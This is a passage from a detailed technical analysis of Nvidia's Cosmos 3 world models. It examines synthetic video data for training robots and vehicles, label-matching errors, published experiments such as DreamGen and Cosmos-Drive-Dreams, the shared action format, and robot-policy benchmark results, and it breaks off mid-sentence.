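| Check generated video | Cosmos Evaluator | Released |
| Run the jobs on many computers | OSMO | Released |
| Use the generator as a packaged service | Cosmos 3 Generator NIM | Promised in June |

GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces open physical AI data factory blueprint for robots and more* reports that Nvidia uses the blueprint for its own driving models, and that Uber and the robotics company Skild AI also use it.

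Later in the year, Nvidia's guidance and online trials for transfer still favored older models. *Sim2Real Data Transfer*, Nvidia's guide to making Omniverse warehouse videos look real, names Cosmos 3 as the successor to Transfer 2.5 but recommends Transfer 2.5, which Nvidia has validated for this job. Teams have to choose between an older model with a tested procedure and a newer one that scores better on benchmarks. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), last updated in August, lists online trials of transfer only for the older models. The Cosmos 3 trial makes video from text or an image, so developers have to download and run the model to test transfer with it.

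A workflow for mobile robots follows the same pattern. MobilityGen, a tool built on Isaac Sim, records a robot's movements through a simulated building. According to Nvidia, it saves the colour video, depth and segmentation together with the robot's position, its speed and a map of free and blocked floor. The developers then gave the colour and segmentation videos to Cosmos Transfer, which varied their appearance. The movement records did not change, so each new video came with the information a navigation policy needs.

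### Where the labels can stop matching

All of these workflows apply the simulator's labels to pictures that the simulator did not make. The labels remain exact for the original scene, but nothing guarantees that the generated video matches them. The model card warns that objects may change shape or disappear, and that developers should not treat the output as physically accurate simulation.

Placement errors matter most for small and distant objects. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide covers 100 pixels at a distance of 5 metres, but only 10 at 50 metres. If the model draws both figures 5 pixels too far to the right, the overlap with the label, measured as intersection over union, is 90 per cent for the nearer figure and 33 per cent for the distant one. Many detection tests require at least 50 per cent. Each video token covers a 32-pixel square, more than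 three times the width of the distant pedestrian, which makes it hard for the generator to place that figure precisely.

The model can also change what an object is while keeping its outline. By default, CosmosWriter gives each object its own colour in the segmentation map but does not indicate what the object is, so the prompt has to include that information. If the prompt does not mention a cardboard box, the model may draw a wooden crate with the same outline, making the label "cardboard box" wrong. Physical labels can become wrong in the same way. If a steel block becomes a block of foam, the simulator's records still list its mass as 20 kilograms, and a robot would learn to expect the wrong weight.

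The model can also add things. It was trained on footage of many warehouses with people in them, so it may put a worker in an empty aisle, particularly if the depth map is vague there. The simulator has no label for this worker. A detector trained on the clip learns to ignore a person in plain view, which is dangerous if the detector is used on a forklift.

Other labels become useless because the object is no longer visible. If a prompt asks for thick fog, the fog may completely hide a pedestrian whose bounding box stays in the data. The box is still in the right place, but training on it teaches the detector to report people where the image shows only grey. The developer could remove such labels or limit the fog based on how far away the objects are.

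Each latent frame after the first represents four video frames, and a gripper's fingers may close slightly earlier or later in the generated video than in the simulation. An error of a few frames does not matter to a program that counts boxes, but it can cause a policy that learns when to lift to drop the box.

Developers can catch many of these errors by repeating the PAIBench-C procedure on their own data. They extract depth or outlines from each generated clip, compare them with the simulator's originals and discard clips that differ too much. This comparison finds moved, missing and added objects, but not a crate in place of a cardboard box. For that, Nvidia offers Cosmos Evaluator, which GamesBeat says automatically scores and filters generated data. It runs on Cosmos Reason, a vision-language model, and such models often miss brief mistakes, so someone still has to check a sample of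 the clips, especially those with small objects, poor visibility or contact between a robot and an object it is handling.

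## Whether generated data improves robots and vehicles

Realistic videos with correct labels help a developer only if a robot or car does better after training on them. Researchers can test this by training the same system twice, once on real data alone and once with generated clips added, and comparing the two versions on the same tasks. *Cosmos 3* reports no such experiment with the model's own videos. The best evidence comes from two 2025 studies, both mainly by Nvidia researchers, that used older video models.

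### What Nvidia measured for Cosmos 3

Nvidia presents Super-Text2Image and Super-Image2Video as examples of how to make Cosmos 3 a better source of synthetic data, but its only evidence for this is benchmark scores and public votes on the pictures and videos. Nvidia also did not train a robot or vehicle in its tests of video transfer or of the five simulated datasets. Its policy for a robot arm learned that arm's movements from real recordings.

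Researchers have used Cosmos 3 in robotics since June, but no one seems to have published an experiment yet in which a robot learned from its videos. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) presents a version of Nano that can show both failed and successful attempts, and compares it with other models on video fidelity. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) describes small robot policies that learn to imitate the reasoner's internal representation of camera images, which involves no generated video. One of Nvidia's November models makes simulated scenes look real while a policy trains in them, according to *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026). It would be easy to test directly whether this helps by training the same policy with and without the realistic images.

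Older results cannot establish whether data generated by Cosmos 3 improves robots and vehicles. Cosmos 3's videos look better than those of earlier Cosmos models, which should help, but a policy may depend on details that quality scores don't measure.

### Changing the weather in recorded drives

The simplest use of a video model is to change the appearance of existing clips. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* with driving models built on Cosmos 1, the first generation. They started with 2,000 real clips that already had lane labels. A language model rewrote each clip's caption for seven conditions, including rain, fog and night. The video model then generated a new clip from each caption and a map of the original scene, and the lane labels stayed the same.

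The researchers then trained a program to locate lane markings and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. They also trained a version with Albumentations, an image-editing library that imitates rain, fog and darkness with simple pixel filters. Both augmented versions used one altered clip for every real one. The scores below penalise both missed and falsely detected lanes, and a perfect score is 1.

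| Test clips | Real clips only | With pixel filters | With Cosmos 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.581 |

Cosmos raised the overall score by 6 per cent and the score in rain by 10 per cent. But the pixel filters, which need almost no compute, produced about half of the gain in rain and fog. The video model added a further 0.020 to 0.023 in every row. The benefit also shrank with more real data, falling in fog from 9.4 per cent with 2,000 real clips to 2.4 per cent with 20,000.

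Ren and colleagues ran a similar test with a driving policy that predicts a car's path over the next five seconds. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths, presumably in metres. With 30,000 real clips, adding 90,000 generated ones cut the error from 1.307 to 1.183. Training on 50,000 real clips alone gave an error of 1.182, so adding the 90,000 generated clips helped about as much as adding 20,000 real ones. With 135,000 real clips, adding generated clips at the same three-to-one ratio reduced the error by only 5 per cent.

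Adding more generated data can also make results worse. A program that detects vehicles in Waymo's driving data scored 0.446 with real clips alone, 0.459 with one generated clip for every two real ones, and 0.439 with equal numbers of each. On 20,000 of Nvidia's own clips, equal numbers worked better than the smaller share of generated clips, so a developer has to test several ratios to find the right one.

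A fair test of video transfer for robot arms would need a baseline that, like the pixel filters, needs little computation. One candidate is to vary the scene inside the simulator. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes doing this for four tasks, such as lifting a banana and opening a drawer, with software that changes the textures, lights, camera positions and placement of objects before rendering each demonstration. Video transfer would have to outperform this method to justify its extra computation.

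### Generating new robot demonstrations

New weather does not teach a robot new movements. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, used a video model to invent whole demonstrations, in four steps:

1. They trained the video model further on recordings of the robot, so that it learned how that robot looks and moves.
2. They gave it a photograph of a scene and a written instruction, and it generated a video of the robot doing the task.
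3. An inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from video, estimated the robot's movements between pairs of frames.
4. A policy trained on the videos together with the estimated movements.

Most of the robot experiments used Alibaba's Wan 2.1, not a Cosmos model. The largest used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks. The researchers trained GR00T N1, an Nvidia model for controlling robots, on 240,000 generated demonstrations plus different amounts of the benchmark's own.

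| RoboCasa demonstrations per task | Success without generated data | Success with generated data |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.6% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 39.9% |
| 300 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

The published percentages correspond to a little over 100 trials per task, or about 2,500 in all, so gains of six to eight points are too large to come from chance variation in the trials. In the comparison with 30 demonstrations per task, however, the video model had trained on 1,200 demonstrations and the policy without generated data on 720, so some of that gain may come from the extra demonstrations.

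Generated demonstrations improved success much less than the benchmark's own. Increasing the benchmark's demonstrations from 100 to 300 per task added 4,800 demonstrations and raised success by 17.5 points, while adding 240,000 generated ones raised it by 7.9. Each doubling of the number of generated demonstrations raised success by roughly the same amount, so each further point required more new demonstrations than the last.

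Jang and colleagues deliberately used few recordings in their tests on real robots, usually 10 per task. They compared versions of GR00T N1 trained on these recordings alone, on these plus generated ones, and on the full set of real recordings.

| Robot | Generated demonstrations per task | Few real recordings | Few real plus generated | Full real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 300 | 37% | 46% | 69% |
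| Franka arm, 3 tasks | 100 | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100 arm, 2 tasks | 30 to 50 | 21% | 46% | 38% |

The full set was 100 recordings per task for the first two robots and 40 or 50 for the third. Generated data helped all three robots, but on the humanoid and the Franka arm it closed less than half of the gap to the full set's results. The tests were small. Each Franka policy had ten attempts per task, so the improvement from 23 to 37 per cent means 11 successes in 30 attempts instead of 7, which could easily be chance.

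Generated videos helped the humanoid perform tasks for which its policy had no real demonstrations. The robot's video model had learned only from 2,884 recordings of picking things up and putting them down. The researchers used it to generate videos of 14 other actions, such as opening a laptop and ironing a shirt, and trained the policy on 50 videos of each. This policy scored an average of 43.2 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for one trained on the original recordings. On 13 tasks in rooms that did not appear in the recordings, the score rose from 0 to 28.5 per cent. These scores include partial credit, so a robot that picked up a bottle without pouring from it received half a point.

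Jang and colleagues also tested whether better video models produce better policies. They generated 7,000 RoboCasa demonstrations with each of eight model versions, including two of Cosmos 1. Versions with higher video scores generally produced more successful policies, which is encouraging for Cosmos 3. But four of the eight had no extra training on the robot and scored far lower than the rest, so the pattern may mostly reflect that difference. Their low scores also mean that a developer should not expect useful demonstrations from a general video model without first recording the robot.

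### Adding rare events on the road

The closest test of Nvidia's plan to generate video of rare events is another experiment by Ren and colleagues with Cosmos 1. The training data for their driving policy had too few sharp left turns and too few pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. They found 1,000 real clips of these scenes, kept 400 for testing and added the other 600 to the training data. They also generated about 3,000 versions of those 600 clips in different weather.

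| Generated clips, as a share of the real data | Error on all driving | Error near vulnerable road users | Error on sharp left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.920 | 0.774 | 1.269 |
| 0.7% | 0.917 | 0.750 | 1.265 |
| 1.3% | 0.919 | 0.697 | 1.203 |
| 2.0% | 0.923 | 0.692 | 1.186 |

A small number of generated clips reduced error by 11 per cent near vulnerable road users and 7 per cent on left turns, while error in ordinary driving stayed about the same. The comparison is stronger because the baseline already included the 600 real clips. However, the generated versions also meant that the policy saw these scenes more often. Repeating the 600 real clips might have achieved part of the same gain, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

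Every generated clip also started from an event that a camera had recorded. If no fleet had filmed a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, for example, developers would need to draw the scene on a map and generate video from that. The policy experiment did not test this use. It also did not measure crashes, because the policy only predicted paths for recorded drives and did not steer a car.

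### Impossible contacts and wrong actions

In a generated video, a robot can move a cup without quite touching it. The error may be hard to see at normal speed, but a policy that copies the movement will close its gripper on air. Jang and colleagues saw such mistakes when they trained a video model on a large, general collection of Franka robot recordings. The model handled new surroundings but got details such as grasping wrong, so they had to add 8 to 11 recordings of each task.

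One remedy is to rebuild the generated movement in a physics simulator, where objects cannot pass through each other. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) describes this for a humanoid that handles objects. Copying the movements directly from the videos gave inaccurate contact between robot and object, and the policy learned poorly. Success improved as the researchers fixed the object's position more reliably and then adjusted the robot's movements to make proper contact. Rewarding the policy for stable contact during training helped further.

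Giving the generator more guidance can also reduce errors. In *From Passive Video to Editable Experience* (2026), policies for a Franka arm succeeded in 41.7 per cent of trials after training on videos generated from a prompt, and in 55.2 per cent when a structured graph also guided the generation. Policies trained on fifty real demonstrations succeeded in 68.5 per cent. The 13.5-point gain from adding the graph is promising but uncertain, because the test covered five tasks with 20 trials each and both results for generated video have a stated spread of about eight points.

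Even a physically correct video can lead to wrong actions, because an inverse dynamics model has to infer the actions from pictures alone. If the robot's arm hides its fingers, the video doesn't show when they closed. A light grip and a hard one may look the same on a metal cup. For the humanoid, Jang and colleagues also used an inverse dynamics model trained only on picking up and putting down objects, although the tasks included hammering and folding.

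The researchers checked the estimated actions by replaying them on a simulated copy of the robot. If the video looks right but the replay goes wrong, the inverse dynamics model that estimated the actions is probably at fault, but most of the problems came from the videos. The researchers used the replays to diagnose errors. They give no success rate for a policy trained only on clips that passed, so the value of replay as a filter is unknown.

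### Repeated errors and AI filters

Errors in generated data do the most harm when they are consistent. Suppose a policy learns where to grasp a cup from 300 generated clips. If the grasp point is off by about 10 millimetres in random directions, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by only about 0.6 millimetres (10 / √300). But if the video model always places the gripper 10 millimetres too high, the average will be 10 millimetres too high however many clips it generates.

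In Jang and colleagues' experiments, Diffusion Policy, an older and simpler model than GR00T N1, did worse on one of the humanoid's four tasks when generated data was added. Its score at hammering fell from 35 per cent with real recordings alone to 15 per cent. The researchers do not explain the drop, and with ten attempts it may be chance. The policy improved on the other three tasks.

Developers often use a vision-language model to remove bad clips. Ren and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to check for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and other visible faults. It rejected 3 per cent of the driving clips. The researchers did not train a detector or policy on the unfiltered clips for comparison, so the filter's effect on driving is unknown.

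The same Qwen model was far stricter in *DreamGen*, where it judged whether a generated robot had completed its task. People accepted 93.8 per cent of the RoboCasa videos from the adapted version of Cosmos 1, the larger GPT-4o accepted 79.2 per cent, and Qwen accepted only 29.2 per cent. Qwen still ranked four video models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.92. It was therefore useful for choosing a model, but as a filter it would have thrown away most of the good clips. Before relying on such a judge, a developer should compare its decisions with human ones on a sample of individual clips.

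### Too few kinds of scene

A thousand generated clips may show far fewer than a thousand distinct situations. The humanoid study produced 137 clips from four real videos. The resulting policy worked on some arrangements outside its training data but failed in tests at 45 degrees and at 0.45 metres. The researchers suggest adding generated clips with the object higher up. In *DreamGen*, someone had to photograph each starting scene, which limits how many different scenes a team can use.

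In *WoVR+* (2026), researchers trained a world model on 500 attempts by a robot policy, used it to generate 512 more, and kept 480 successful ones. Training the policy on successful attempts raised its success rate from 71 to 91 per cent when every test began from a fixed arrangement, but only from 72.7 to 76.6 per cent when the starting arrangement varied. The exact percentages fit 128 or 256 trials, few enough that the four-point gain could be due to chance.

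Those figures reflect the combined effect of generating attempts and filtering them. Because the filter keeps only successes, the training data contains no examples of mistakes or how to recover from them. The researchers concluded that the filtered demonstrations were useful but incomplete, and then trained policies by trial and error inside the world model, using failures as well.

### The claim of months to days

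Analyst firm Futurum Group writes in *NVIDIA Cosmos 3 and Open Agent Tools* that the cut from months to days Nvidia promised at launch would be a significant change for developers if Cosmos 3 can deliver it at a meaningful scale.

*Cosmos 3* reports that Nvidia's new system for preparing its own training data cut large captioning jobs from months to weeks, through better storage and more efficient distribution of the work across many computers. This is the closest figure in the paper to an estimate of how long a customer needs to train a robot, but it does not measure that.

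*DreamGen* allows a rough check of one part of the cycle. Generating the 240,000 RoboCasa demonstrations took 54 hours on 1,500 Nvidia L40 GPUs, or about 20 minutes of GPU time each. This fits "days", but only for a company with 1,500 GPUs. A laboratory with eight would need about 14 months, or about 13 hours for a single task with 300 demonstrations, assuming the same GPU time per clip. Cosmos 3 and newer chips will have different speeds, but the total time will still depend heavily on the number of clips and GPUs.

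A team that generates data must also record its robot, adapt the video model, check the clips, train the policy and test it on the real machine, then repeat much of this when the policy fails. For easy tasks, collecting more real data may be faster. The humanoid's full set had 90 more recordings for most tasks than the small one. If each took two minutes, recording them would take three hours per task. Training on the full set gave 69 per cent success, compared with 46 per cent for the small set plus generated data.

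The time savings are likely larger where recording is slow, for example when a robot has to work in hundreds of different buildings or a car has to handle events that happen once in a million kilometres. Nvidia could test its claim by having two teams, one with Cosmos 3 and one without, bring the same robot to the same success rate, and counting the days each takes.

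## How the model predicts and chooses actions

*DreamGen* needed a separate inverse dynamics model to estimate the robot's movements from the generated video. Cosmos 3 can make this estimate itself, because Nvidia trained its generator on video together with recorded movement. The same training lets the model predict how a given movement will change a scene and, after further training on a particular robot, choose which movement to make.

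### One format for cars, cameras, hands and arms

To train one network on cars, robot arms and human hands, Nvidia records how things move through space instead of the commands that control them. Those commands differ between machines (a car's computer sets a steering angle, while a robot arm's controller sets the force of its motors), and a person's hand has no control signal that could be read from a video. In *Cosmos 3*, an action has up to three parts: the movement of the main camera, the movement of each hand or gripper, and the state of the grasp.

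To describe a movement, software compares two poses. A pose is a position *p* together with an orientation *R*, and engineers combine the two in one matrix *T*. The action at time *t* is the relative pose

$$\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}\,T_t$$

Written separately for rotation and position, this is

$$\Delta R_t = R_{t-1}^{\top} R_t, \qquad \Delta p_t = R_{t-1}^{\top}\,(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

The factor in front expresses the movement in the moving object's own frame of reference. A car at 72 kilometres an hour covers two metres in a tenth of a second. On a map, this changes the north coordinate if the car drives north and the east coordinate if it drives east. In the car's own frame, both movements are "two metres forward", so the network does not have to learn to drive separately for each compass direction.

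The change in position takes three numbers, and the change in orientation takes six. Three angles would be enough for orientation in principle, but angles jump, since a turn just past 180 degrees becomes one of almost −180, and neural networks have trouble learning jumps. The six numbers change smoothly, and software converts the network's output back into an exact rotation.

The grasp state is the current value, not a change. A gripper that stays closed around a cup and one that stays open both show no change, so the change alone would not show whether the robot is holding anything.

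With nine numbers for each pose, one for each gripper and three for each fingertip, actions have these lengths:

| Embodiment | Camera movement | Hand or gripper movement | Grasp state | Numbers per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or vehicle | Yes | None | None | 9 |
| One robot arm with a fixed camera | None | One gripper | Opening of the gripper | 10 |
| Two-armed robot with a camera on its head | Yes | Two grippers | Opening of both grippers | 29 |
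| Person with a camera on the head | Yes | Two wrists | Positions of ten fingertips | 57 |

Since the lists differ in length and meaning, each embodiment *k* has its own input layer, which turns an action *x* into a token *z*, and its own output layer, which turns the network's result *h* back into an action:

$$z = W_{\text{in}}^{(k)}x + b_{\text{in}}^{(k)}, \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{out}}^{(k)}h + b_{\text{out}}^{(k)}$$

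In Nano, a token has 4,096 numbers, so even the input layer for human hands has only about 238,000 parameters out of the model's 16 billion. All embodiments share the rest of the network. Software scales every action value to a range of roughly −1 to 1, because otherwise a car's movement in metres would outweigh a finger's movement in millimetres.

This format lets Nvidia use recordings that contain no commands, but it loses information. When a gripper presses a lid onto a jar, for example, the motors push hard but the gripper hardly moves, so the recorded action is close to zero. A network can learn from such records where a gripper goes, but not how hard it pushes. Similarly, the model can produce a path for a car, but a separate controller has to turn that path into steering and braking.

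### Predicting the video, the action or both

The generator uses these tokens for three tasks, which differ only in which tokens are clean and which start as noise. Suppose a camera has taken one picture of a gripper ten centimetres to the left of a cup.

| Mode | Clean tokens | Noisy tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | The picture and the actions | The later video | Given "ten centimetres to the right", show the gripper reaching the cup |
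| Inverse dynamics | The whole video | The actions | Given a video of the gripper reaching the cup, infer "ten centimetres to the right" |
| Policy | The picture | The actions and the later video | Given the instruction "pick up the cup", generate the movement and a video of the result |

With $v_0$ for the picture, *v* for the later video, *a* for the actions and *l* for the text, the model draws its output from these probability distributions:

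$$\text{forward: } p(v \mid v_0, a, l) \qquad \text{inverse: } p(a \mid v_0, v, l) \qquad \text{policy: } p(a, v \mid v_0, l)$$

Each action describes the movement from one video frame to the next, so 32 actions connect 33 frames. The compressor turns those 33 frames into nine latent frames, and each latent frame after the first spans four actions.

The three tasks differ in difficulty. In inverse dynamics, the video usually allows only one answer, except for hidden movements. In forward dynamics, the model needs to know how objects react, such as whether the cup slides or tips over when the gripper touches it. A policy has many correct answers. If a glass stands in front of the cup, the arm can pass the glass on either side, but the average of these two paths goes through it. A network that outputs a single best estimate directly tends towards that average. Removing noise step by step lets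 the model produce one of the two paths instead.

In policy mode, the model denoises the actions and the video of their expected result together, and each influences the other through joint attention. *Cosmos 3* reports that the predicted videos agree with what a simulator shows when it carries out the same actions, so a developer can watch the video to see what the policy is about to do.

Forward dynamics can replace a test on a real robot. A developer runs a policy's proposed movements through the model and checks whether, for example, a cup ends up in the right place. The released general models need the whole series of actions in advance, while Nvidia's interactive models from November accept actions as the video runs.

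### Where the 61,300 hours come from

Nvidia's action data for mid-training consists of 8.4 million recordings totaling 61,300 hours, and two thirds of it shows people rather than machines.

| Source | Hours | Share | Origin of the movement data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person video of human hands | 41,300 | 67.4% | Pose of the head camera and 21 points on each hand |
| Vehicles | 10,000 | 16.3% | Nvidia's own driving logs |
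| Robots | 5,400 | 8.7% | Measured positions of arms and grippers |
| Moving cameras | 4,600 | 7.5% | Software estimates from pre-training videos |

The human recordings come from a private dataset of people handling objects while wearing head-mounted cameras. Collecting them does not require a robot, but a five-fingered hand can do things that a two-jaw gripper cannot, so most robots cannot directly use some of what the network learns from these recordings.

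The robot data comes from public datasets, and one make of robot, AgiBot, accounts for 4,370 hours, or 81 per cent of it. The Franka Panda, an arm common in research laboratories, accounts for 442 hours, and a robot developed at Google for 351. The remainder includes 67 hours that people recorded without a robot, using a hand-held gripper.

Nvidia kept failed attempts along with successful ones. Without the failures, the model would probably predict a successful grasp even when the gripper closes beside the cup. Nvidia also kept moments when a robot stands still, but marked them so that training could use fewer.

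### What mid-training adds

To test whether this data helps, Nvidia trained pairs of models for four tasks. One model in each pair started from the pre-trained generator, which had never processed an action, and the other started from the mid-trained generator. Both then had the same further training on data for the task.

In the driving test, the model had to produce a car's path from a six-second video. In the camera test, it had to generate a video that follows a given camera path. In the other two tests, it received a first picture and a series of movements, by a person's hands or a robot arm, and had to predict the video.

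For driving and cameras, the measure is the error in the path, in metres. For hands and the robot arm, it is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the predicted and recorded pictures pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{E}$$

Here *E* is the mean squared error of the pixels and *M* is the highest value a pixel can have. The result is in decibels, and an increase of three decibels means *E* has fallen by about half.

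| Task | Super, without | Super, with | Nano, without | Nano, with | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, path error (lower is better) | 1.32 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 9.29 |
| Camera, path error (lower is better) | 1.82 | 0.99 | 1.61 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Hands, PSNR (higher is better) | 15.34 | 16.19 | 15.22 | 16.12 | 9.36 |
| Robot arm, PSNR (higher is better) | 22.69 | 26.04 | 23.24 | 25.52 | 22.99 |

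Mid-training improved all eight results. It cut Super's path error by 32 per cent in driving and 46 per cent for cameras. Super's squared pixel error fell by more than half for the robot arm, a gain of 3.35 decibels, and by about 18 per cent for hands. Nano beats Super on three of the four tasks without mid-training, but Super is ahead on all four with it.

The huge lead in driving is weak evidence of the models' general ability. A single camera cannot measure absolute distance, but Nvidia trained its models on some of its own driving recordings and tested them on others, so the models could learn how large things look from those cameras. The other models, Depth Anything 3 and VGGT, estimate geometry from any kind of video. The detailed scores fit this explanation. Nano's frame-to-frame error is 25 times smaller than Depth Anything 3's in distance, but only about a third smaller in rotation,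 which does not depend on scale.

The camera test has a different bias. Nvidia used Depth Anything 3 to estimate the camera paths in the test clips, measure the paths in the generated videos and help label its own training data. If that program has systematic errors, such as making long paths too short, Nvidia's models could have learned them in training, but the two competing models probably could not.

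Nvidia attributes the gains to the action data, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Mid-training also included ordinary video of robots, traffic and hands at work, which may account for some of the benefit. Another problem is that the robot test uses DROID, a public collection of Franka arm recordings that was also in the mid-training data, so the mid-trained models trained on it twice. The largest gain in pixel accuracy is on this test.

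### Learning a new environment

LIBERO-10 is a cleaner test because it isn't among the listed sources of robot data. It is a set of ten tasks in a simulated environment, with one camera on the robot's wrist and another beside the robot. Nvidia trained two versions of Nano on these tasks and tested each one at intervals during training, with 50 attempts per task.

| Training steps | With mid-training | Without mid-training |
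|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| 1,500 | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| 2,000 | 97.4% | 95.2% |

After 500 steps, the mid-trained version succeeded in 123 of 500 attempts and the version without mid-training in none. By 2,000 steps, they succeeded in 487 and 476, a difference small enough to be chance. Mid-training made learning faster but hardly changed the final result. The faster learning matters most to developers who have little data or computing time.

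Nvidia describes the LIBERO test as adaptation to an unseen embodiment and environment. The environment was new, but the robot is a simulated Franka Panda, and mid-training included 442 hours of data from the real robot. Scores above 95 per cent also make it hard to tell good policies apart. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues audit widely used benchmarks of this type for tasks that a policy can solve by a shortcut, score differences that are not statistically significant, and gradual overfitting as many teams tune their models on the same tasks.

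### Whether one body's data helps another

Sharing one network across embodiments makes sense only if training on one improves performance on another. To test this on pairs of embodiments, Nvidia trained one model on the first embodiment for 2,000 steps and another on an equal mixture of both for 4,000 steps, so that both models had the same amount of training on the first. It then tested both models on the first embodiment.

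Data from similar robots helped most. Adding data from the Google robot improved video prediction for the WidowX, a small research arm, by 1.39 decibels. Driving data, which also comes from a moving camera, improved prediction for moving cameras by 0.86 decibels, and data from the Google robot improved it almost as much, by 0.79. The researchers suggest that prediction for moving cameras benefits from general knowledge, such as that objects stay in place when the view changes.

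The mixed models also trained for twice as many steps in total, so some of their gain could come from 2,000 extra steps on any video. A third model trained on one embodiment plus video without actions would have shown how much.

Human data matters most for Nvidia's plan because it makes up most of the hours. Mixing it with AgiBot data improved prediction for that robot by just 0.13 decibels, a 3 per cent reduction in squared error. Training the model on human hands first and on AgiBot afterwards helped more. Prediction improved by 0.94 decibels after 5,000 steps and by roughly 1.3 to 1.6 decibels later, when squared error was 26 to 31 per cent lower. But this model had more training overall than the one that began directly with AgiBot. The figures also measure how well the model predicts video of a robot, not whether human data helps a robot complete more tasks.

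### A policy for one robot arm

To produce a working policy, Nvidia trained Nano further on DROID, a dataset of 76,000 recordings (350 hours) from 564 scenes. All of them use a Franka arm with a two-jawed gripper at a table. This time Nvidia removed failed attempts and idle frames, since the policy would learn to copy them.

The policy receives a short instruction, the arm's current state and three camera images. Software combines the images into one, with a large view from the wrist above two smaller views from beside the robot. The policy then generates 32 actions, which the arm carries out at 15 a second, for about 2.1 seconds of motion. To keep the arm moving without a pause, the computer has to finish the next prediction before the arm finishes these actions.

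If the model predicted fewer actions at a time, the computer would have to run it more often. But with 32 actions per prediction, the arm can move for two seconds using one set of images. If the cup slips out of the gripper after half a second, the arm carries out the remaining actions as if it were still holding the cup. The policy can correct the mistake only in its next prediction. Nvidia reports that the policy often did so on real robots, by trying again after a failed grasp.

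This policy uses its own action format instead of the shared one. Each action has eight values, according to Nvidia's *Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID* (2026), the model card for a smaller version. For this arm, they are the target angles of seven joints and the opening of the gripper. An arm's controller can carry out joint angles directly, while a relative pose must first be converted into them. Nvidia therefore replaced the action layers and trained the new ones from scratch. Anything the policy gained from training on cars, cameras and human hands must be in the shared part of the network.

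The policy predicts video along with the actions, and most of the computation goes into the video, even though the software never turns it into pictures. In the smaller version, the canvas fills a frame of 736 by 544 pixels, or 391 tokens. Nine latent frames therefore have 3,519 video tokens, compared with 32 action tokens. Each prediction takes four denoising steps, and guidance requires two runs of the generator per step, for a total of eight.

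Models that predict actions and video together are called world-action models. Many other robot policies, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, are vision-language-action models, which produce actions from images and an instruction without predicting what the scene will look like. Supporters of world-action models argue that predicting video forces a network to represent the effects of its movements. Video also gives the network far more information to learn from than the actions, which are only eight numbers per step. The main objection is that predicting video uses computation to produce thousands of tokens that nobody will look at. Testing whether video prediction helps would require training the same network on the same recordings with and without it, which Nvidia's comparisons with other policies do not do.

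### Results on RoboLab

RoboLab is Nvidia's own benchmark, with 120 simulated tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl. Each task comes with a vague instruction, which might be "clear the table", a default one, and a specific one, which might name the object and the container. Each policy in the table below had further training on DROID and made ten attempts per task.

| Policy | Vague | Default | Specific |
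|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano policy | 20.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| The same without mid-training | 16.7% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| π0.5 | 15.2% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| DreamZero (Nvidia) | 14.9% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| π0-FAST (Physical Intelligence) | 9.2% | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 5.4% | 7.2% | 5.3% |

In 1,200 attempts each with specific instructions, Nvidia's policy succeeded 39.7 per cent of the time and π0.5 succeeded 28.1 per cent of the time, a gap too large to be due to chance. But on default instructions, the version without mid-training did only about as well as π0.5, so starting from a large video generator does not necessarily produce a better policy. The advantage came with mid-training, which included DROID itself.

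*Cosmos 3* states that the policy beats all earlier models at every level of difficulty and with every type of instruction, but the detailed scores show an exception for complex tasks with vague instructions. The policy succeeded in 4.1 per cent of those attempts, no better than DreamZero and slightly below π0.5, at 5.3 per cent. That gap from π0.5 is two successes in 170 attempts, so all three policies are better described as equally bad at these tasks.

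When instructions went from specific to vague, success fell by 48 per cent for Nvidia's policy, 46 per cent for π0.5 and 38 per cent for DreamZero. Nvidia's policy contains a reasoner that can describe a scene and plan a task in words, but the policy handled vague instructions no better than the others, which suggests that this ability doesn't carry over to choosing actions. A developer could use the reasoner to rewrite a vague instruction before the policy acts on it, as the reasoner already does for video prompts.

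### RoboArena and MolmoSpaces

RoboLab runs entirely in simulation, and Nvidia's staff conduct the tests. *RoboArena* (2025) presents a benchmark that researchers from several universities and Nvidia developed for real robots. Anyone with the DROID equipment can take part. Each evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records which did better. Software then calculates a rating for each policy from the comparisons.

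On 30 May, two days before Cosmos 3 came out, Nvidia's policy was in first place.

| Policy | Rating | Standard deviation | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano policy | 1,870 | 122.1 | 20 |
| Spirit v1.6 | 1,785 | 43 | 157 |
| DreamZero | 1,732 | 37.5 | 211 |
| WALL-OSS | 1,657 | 66.4 | 48 |
| π0.5 | 1,555 | 24.3 | 799 |

The standard deviation indicates how uncertain a rating is. For the difference between two ratings, assuming that their errors are independent, it is

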